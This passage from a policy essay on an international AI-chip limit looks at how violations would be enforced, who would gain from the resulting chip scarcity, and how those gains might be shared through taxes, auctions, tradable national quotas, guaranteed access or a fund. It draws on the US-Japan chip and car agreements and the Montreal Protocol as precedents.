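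A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone would also struggle to make a credible threat to build one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to choose between letting a secret project continue and restarting their own. The threat is easier to believe from a government that fears defeat more than AI, but that government would be more tempted to cheat.

The threat to resume also favours the country with more chips. Suppose again that the United States has 72 units of computing power and China has 10, and that progress depends only on computing power. If China cheated with all its chips for six months, it would complete 60 unit-months of work. The United States could then resume and catch up in about one month, even if China continued. If the United States cheated for six months, it would complete 432 unit-months, and China would fall further behind every month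 after that, even if it resumed too. Better Chinese algorithms could narrow the gap, but China would still need some other threat, such as a cut in rare-earth exports or a switch that could disable American chips.

Both countries would also need a response to small violations, since neither would want to restart an AI race over 500 missing chips. They could subtract the excess from the violator's next quota, plus a penalty. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change required a country that exceeded its emissions limit to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. Canada was far above its limit and left the protocol before the penalty could apply, and a violator of a chip agreement might do the same.

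## Who gains when chip supply is limited, and can the gain be shared?

Governments are less likely to keep an agreement that seems mainly to enrich foreign companies. Nvidia and TSMC might well profit from a limit on AI chips, because buyers would pay more for each chip, but the companies would also sell fewer. Whether their profits rose overall would depend on how buyers reacted to higher prices and on who owned the right to make or sell the chips still allowed.

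### How a limit creates a scarcity gain

Suppose chip companies sell 10 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $8,000 to make. They take in $300 billion, spend $80 billion and keep $220 billion. An agency then limits sales to 8 million chips a year. Buyers compete for the smaller supply, and the price rises until they want to buy only 8 million.

The size of the price rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1%. If elasticity is the same at every price:

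new price = old price × (old quantity ÷ new quantity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

| Elasticity | New price | Sellers' profit | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37,500 | $236 billion | Up $16 billion |
| 1.36 | About $35,300 | About $219 billion | Down $1 billion |
| 2 | About $33,500 | About $204 billion | Down $16 billion |

With an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same $300 billion as before, and sellers save the $16 billion it would have cost to make the other 2 million chips. With an elasticity of 2, buyers are more sensitive to price, and sellers lose more from the missing sales than they gain from the higher price. In this example, sellers break even at an elasticity of about 1.33. Nobody knows the true elasticity for AI chips, so it is uncertain whether a limit would enrich Nvidia.

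A seller that already restricts its output has less to gain. A company without competitors makes the most profit when:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

At a price of $30,000 and a cost of $8,000, this gives an elasticity of about 1.36, the middle row of the table. Such a company has already chosen its most profitable output, so a forced cut can only reduce its profit. Companies that compete with each other could gain much more. None would cut output alone, since its rivals would take its customers, and antitrust law forbids them to agree on a cut. A treaty would impose the cut on all of them at once. Nvidia is probably between these two cases, because it has rivals but designed about two-thirds of the AI compute in use.

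People who already own chips gain from any price rise, whatever the elasticity, because they have no sales to lose. Suppose a company owns a million used chips worth $20,000 each, and new chips sell for $30,000. If both prices rise by a quarter, the company is $5 billion richer. It would pay $3 billion more for its next 400,000 chips, as would a newcomer, but the newcomer would have no gain to offset the increase. Developers that rent most of their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, would be closer to the newcomer's position unless long contracts fixed their prices.

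All this applies to limits on making or selling chips. A limit on using them could have the opposite effect, because it removes a reason to buy them. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, and MIRI's draft would ban nearly all large training runs. If demand fell by more than supply, chips would get cheaper, and Nvidia and the data-centre owners would lose money. The companies with the best existing models would gain instead, since nobody could train a better one.

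### Memory chips, cars and ozone

Governments have restricted chip supply before. In 1986 the United States accused Japanese companies of selling memory chips below cost, and the two governments agreed on minimum prices. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the minimum prices guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, with Japanese companies producing about 90% of the output. An agreement meant to help American industry therefore rewarded its main competitors. In *The US-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement*, Baldwin also argues that the price floor forced companies to cut capacity, raised world prices and made the market work like a cartel.

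American computer makers did not oppose the agreement at first, but they turned against it when memory prices rose. The Reagan administration's complaint was that Japan was violating the agreement, so in March 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*).

Samsung of South Korea, then a newcomer to memory, was not a party to the agreement but could still sell at the higher prices. By 1992 it was the world's largest maker of the main type of computer memory. The agreement was only one reason for its rise, as demand for memory was also booming in the late 1980s. But a chip limit that left out a capable producer would give that producer the same opportunity.

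Cars are a better precedent for a quota, because Japan limited the number it exported. Japanese carmakers had 21% of the American market in 1980, according to American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*. In 1981, under American pressure, Japan agreed to export no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States, and its government divided that quota among the carmakers.

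Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, estimated that Japan's quota on car exports to the US cost American buyers about $13 billion up to 1990, in 1983 dollars, while American carmakers gained about $10 billion. A tariff that restrained imports equally would have raised about $11 billion for the US government. Because the US let Japan hand out the quota for free, it lost about $3 billion overall instead of gaining about $8 billion.

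Japanese car companies built factories in the United States, where the export limit did not apply. American Compass, a conservative think tank, considers this a success. City Journal, which is much more critical of the policy, quotes American Compass's claim that the restraint brought 26,600 car-assembly jobs to the South and Midwest. A chip quota that covered only some countries would likewise encourage companies to build factories in countries it did not cover.

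The companies also sent better cars, since the quota limited the number of vehicles, not their value. *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81* (Feenstra, 1984) attributes much of the first year's price rise to this improvement. Nvidia could respond to a quota on the number of chips by making each chip more powerful, which is another reason to count in H100-equivalents.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals is the most useful precedent, because the US government anticipated that limiting supply would raise producers' profits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave production quotas to the five American manufacturers in proportion to their 1986 output. EPA officials calculated that the manufacturers could earn an extra $7.2 billion as the cuts pushed up prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. They proposed fees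 to collect this windfall, partly so that manufacturers would not delay switching to safer substitutes.

It wasn't clear that the EPA could charge such fees without a new law. Hembra (1989) told the Senate that Congress's auditors had examined the question. Congress passed a tax the same year. The 1990 rate was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to ILSR, an American nonprofit. The tax raised a lot of money, and production fell faster than the treaty required. Rooper (2024) draws on the tax to design a fee on carbon-intensive imports.

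So a government can cut supply and take much of the resulting windfall. But Congress could tax all five manufacturers, while the profits from AI chips arise in several countries. The US Treasury also kept the revenue, and the poorer countries that had to give up the chemicals got help from a separate fund.

### Who is earning the scarcity gain today

AI chips are so scarce that their makers already earn scarcity gains without a treaty. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so the goods it sold cost about a quarter of its revenue to make, much like the chips in the invented example. The memory maker SK Hynix reported even higher profits relative to its sales (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TSMC's third-quarter net profit rose 68.7%, setting a record for the sixth quarter in a row (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익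 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

| Company | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Operating profit as a share of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | About $79 billion | 80% | Nam |
| Nvidia (to 25 October) | $115.8 billion | 67% | Nvidia |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 59% | 박 |

SK Hynix's results suggest how much of the gain comes from scarcity. Its revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, while its costs rose by only about 60%, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices, including those of newer and more expensive products, rather than from making more memory. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company's customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, and that it has in effect sold its output through 2029.

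A limit on AI processors might reduce the memory makers' gains, because fewer processors need less memory. At present, a cut of a fifth would hardly affect them, since they would still have more orders than they could fill. Fourteen large cloud companies have signed long-term contracts for more than half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity, and the contracts set a price range, which partly protects these customers from price rises. If a limit made memory even scarcer, part of the gain would go to those companies, while a university or a small developer would pay the full market price.

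Demand was constant in the invented example, but Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year. Suppose demand doubles, and without a limit the companies would sell 20 million chips at $30,000 each and make a profit of $440 billion. If the agency holds sales at 10 million and elasticity is 1, the price rises to $60,000 and profit to $520 billion. If elasticity is 2, the price rises to about $42,400 and profit is only about $344 billion. Depending on elasticity, a freeze lasting years could therefore make the chip companies far richer than they would otherwise be, or cost them far more than the first year's figures suggest.

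Governments are already competing for chipmakers' profits. According to an unnamed industry source in Lee (2026), *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*, the deputy US trade representative told South Korea's trade minister in June 2026 that the United States deserved a share of SK Hynix's and Samsung's profits because American companies had bought so many of their chips. A senior Korean official confirmed this without giving details, but the Korean trade ministry said it knew nothing about it. If the account is true, it suggests that a country that mostly buys memory would also expect a share of any gain from a treaty.

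### What export controls have cost, and who collects

American export controls have cost Nvidia money because they close off a market without making its chips scarcer elsewhere. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. But its total revenue kept growing because other customers wanted more chips than it could deliver.

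The US government then began charging for exceptions. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Later, President Trump asked Jensen Huang for 50% of the revenue from the more powerful H200. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to an interview transcript that Cameron (2026) describes in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

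The arrangement has raised very little because China has bought few H200s. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to October, then left China out of its next forecast. A 25% share of those sales is $600 million, less than 1% of Nvidia's net income for the same three months.

Charging for exemptions also gives a government a reason to allow more of them. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the first deal, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips". An international agency that sold exemptions to its own limit would invite the same criticism. Such charges are also legally questionable in the United States, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

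CSIS argues that restrictions can also open markets for rival suppliers, as they may have done for Huawei in China. Samsung's rise in the 1980s makes this plausible. Suppliers therefore have good reason to worry about controls that bind only them, but the argument applies much less to a worldwide limit, because Huawei would have a quota too.

### Selling permits or taxing each chip

An agency that wanted to keep the scarcity gain away from chip companies could auction the right to make each chip. In the first case of the invented example, the price rises by $7,500 on each of 8 million chips, so up to $60 billion a year could go to the agency. The sellers would keep $176 billion, $44 billion less than before the limit.

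The $60 billion is far from guaranteed. If the data-centre companies had to buy the permits, Nvidia could raise its price to $37,500, which would make a permit worthless. The agency would do better to make the chip designers bid for permits, but there are only a few of them, and they might bid low. A minimum bid of $7,500 would solve much of this problem, though it would make the auction very close to a tax.

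Giving permits away would be politically easier than selling them, but it would probably be a mistake. When the European Union began its carbon market in 2005, it gave power companies most of their permits for free. The companies raised electricity prices to reflect the permits' value and kept the extra revenue. Since 2013, most power companies have had to buy their permits. Governments can therefore correct the mistake later, but by then the companies will have had years of windfalls.

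Chip companies would fight an auction, and so would the governments that tax them. The United States and Taiwan would lose some corporate tax revenue, while tens of billions of dollars would go to an international body. Sixty billion dollars is several hundred times the IAEA's yearly budget for safeguards. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because some American politicians object to paying an international authority for minerals mined from the seabed. Governments would be more likely to accept an auction they ran themselves, with a fixed share of the proceeds going abroad.

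An agency funded by permit sales might also choose the limit that raised the most money instead of the safest one. Its members could avoid this by setting its budget separately, so that the inspectors' salaries did not depend on the number of permits sold.

**A windfall tax** takes a share of unusually high profits, but somebody has to decide what counts as unusual. South Koreans have been arguing about this since their chip companies began breaking profit records. *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026) quotes an industry official who asked, "How much gain is 'normal,' and at what point does it become excess?" Experts at a government forum in July had not agreed on whether to start from operating profit or net profit.

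A fixed tax on each chip, like the American tax on ozone-damaging chemicals, avoids the argument. A tax of $7,500 would raise the same $60 billion as the auction. Buyers would pay no more as long as the companies still sold all 8 million chips, because $37,500 is already the highest price at which that many will sell. The main drawback is that chip demand rises and falls sharply. A tax that looked modest in a boom could make companies cut output well below the limit in a slump, so the rate would need regular revision.

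South Korea plans instead to put the extra revenue that the chip boom brings in from ordinary taxes into a "Future Fund", to be spent on young people, new industries, regional development and education (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). In August officials expected at least 100 trillion won. By December the figure was at least 200 trillion, or about $150 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

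That would be one of the largest attempts by any government to share the gains from AI, but it would share them only among Koreans. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) reports that Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon told an international conference in June that the benefits of AI should not go to only a few countries and companies. Under the current plan, Kenya would get nothing from the Future Fund, and Korean voters would probably object to giving it a share.

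### Giving every country a quota it can sell

Another way to share the gain is to give each country a quota of new chips and let it sell what it doesn't use. Who gains most depends on how the agency divides the total. Suppose it gives out quotas for 8 million chips a year by population, and the quota for one chip sells for $7,500.

| Country | Share of the world's people | Yearly quota | What it would probably do |
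|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | About 0.7% | About 56,000 chips | Sell most of it, for up to $420 million |
| India | About 18% | About 1.4 million chips | Keep some and sell the rest |
| United States | About 4% | About 330,000 chips | Buy millions more |

American companies would have to spend $44 billion a year on quotas for about 5.9 million chips to keep the country's 78% share of new AI compute. The Senate seems very unlikely to approve such a treaty. Nvidia could also raise its own prices, as it could with permits for buyers, which would make the quotas worth much less to Kenya.

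A division based on existing shares would suit the United States, but most of the world would gain nothing from it. If the agency announced that it would measure those shares in a future year, such as 2028, countries would rush to buy chips before then. The EPA avoided this problem by using figures from 1986, the year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A chip agency would also have to choose a year that had already passed.

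Trading quotas would not make anyone less safe as long as every chip still went to a monitored facility. But it could concentrate chips even further, because the richest companies would buy the most quotas. A poor country that sold its quota would receive money but might still have no computing power of its own. Some governments would happily accept that, but others, such as India's, would want a domestic AI industry and might refuse to sell.

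### Guaranteed access

The IAEA has already dealt with a similar fear of exclusion. Countries that buy reactor fuel abroad worry that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A member can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply fails, as long as it has kept its safeguards commitments. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million to set up the reserve.

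A reserve of AI chips would be less useful, because chips in a warehouse soon go out of date. The agency could reserve time in monitored data centres instead. If it took 1% of one year's 8 million chips, it would have 80,000, enough to give each of 100 countries 800 chips running around the clock for hospitals, universities or models in local languages. At $2 per chip-hour, the scheme would cost about $1.4 billion a year, a small part of what an auction might raise.

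Inspectors would still have to watch what each country did with its share, since 800 H100s could exceed MIRI's training cap in about five weeks. The contracts would also have to prevent the host government from cutting a country off by itself, or the guarantee would fail when that country needed it. The United States would probably resist that condition, because it would have to keep serving governments it had sanctioned.

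Cloud companies would have less reason to object if they received the market price, but some of the countries the scheme was meant to help might be suspicious. During the debate over the fuel reserve, several developing countries feared that suppliers would use it as an excuse to stop them from enriching uranium themselves. Brazil or India could similarly suspect that rented chips were meant to replace any right to build their own data centres.

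### A fund, and a vote on how to spend it

According to an account from the Clinton White House, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London in 1990 to fully phase out the main ozone-damaging chemicals and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. The first Bush administration had opposed a new fund before giving way. China and India had stayed out of the treaty, partly because of the cost, and both joined within two years of the London meeting. The fund has since received roughly $4 billion, a modest sum for the amount of cooperation it bought.

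A similar fund for AI could pay for computing time, technical training and local inspectors. Deciding how much each country should get would be harder, because nobody can estimate what Tanzania loses if a more capable AI model arrives ten years late. The ozone fund, by contrast, pays the extra cost of switching to a substitute, which an engineer can estimate for a particular refrigerator factory.

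Rich countries' finance ministries would resist an open-ended commitment, and Congress has often paid American contributions to the UN late. A fixed share of a tax on each chip would be more dependable than yearly donations. China's role would cause conflict because China was the ozone fund's largest recipient, but the United States would expect it to pay into a chip fund.

The ozone fund also shows how countries without much industry can have power over how money is spent. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group, so neither group can spend the money over the other's objections.

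Seats on a chip agency could work in the same way, but the United States and China would object to any vote that let other countries change the safety limits. They could fairly say that a larger council would react more slowly to a dangerous model. A compromise could let states without chips vote on access, the fund and exceptions for uses such as medicine, while a smaller group sets the limits on training. Kenya would then have a say over most of the benefits but would still be bound by training limits that others had chosen.
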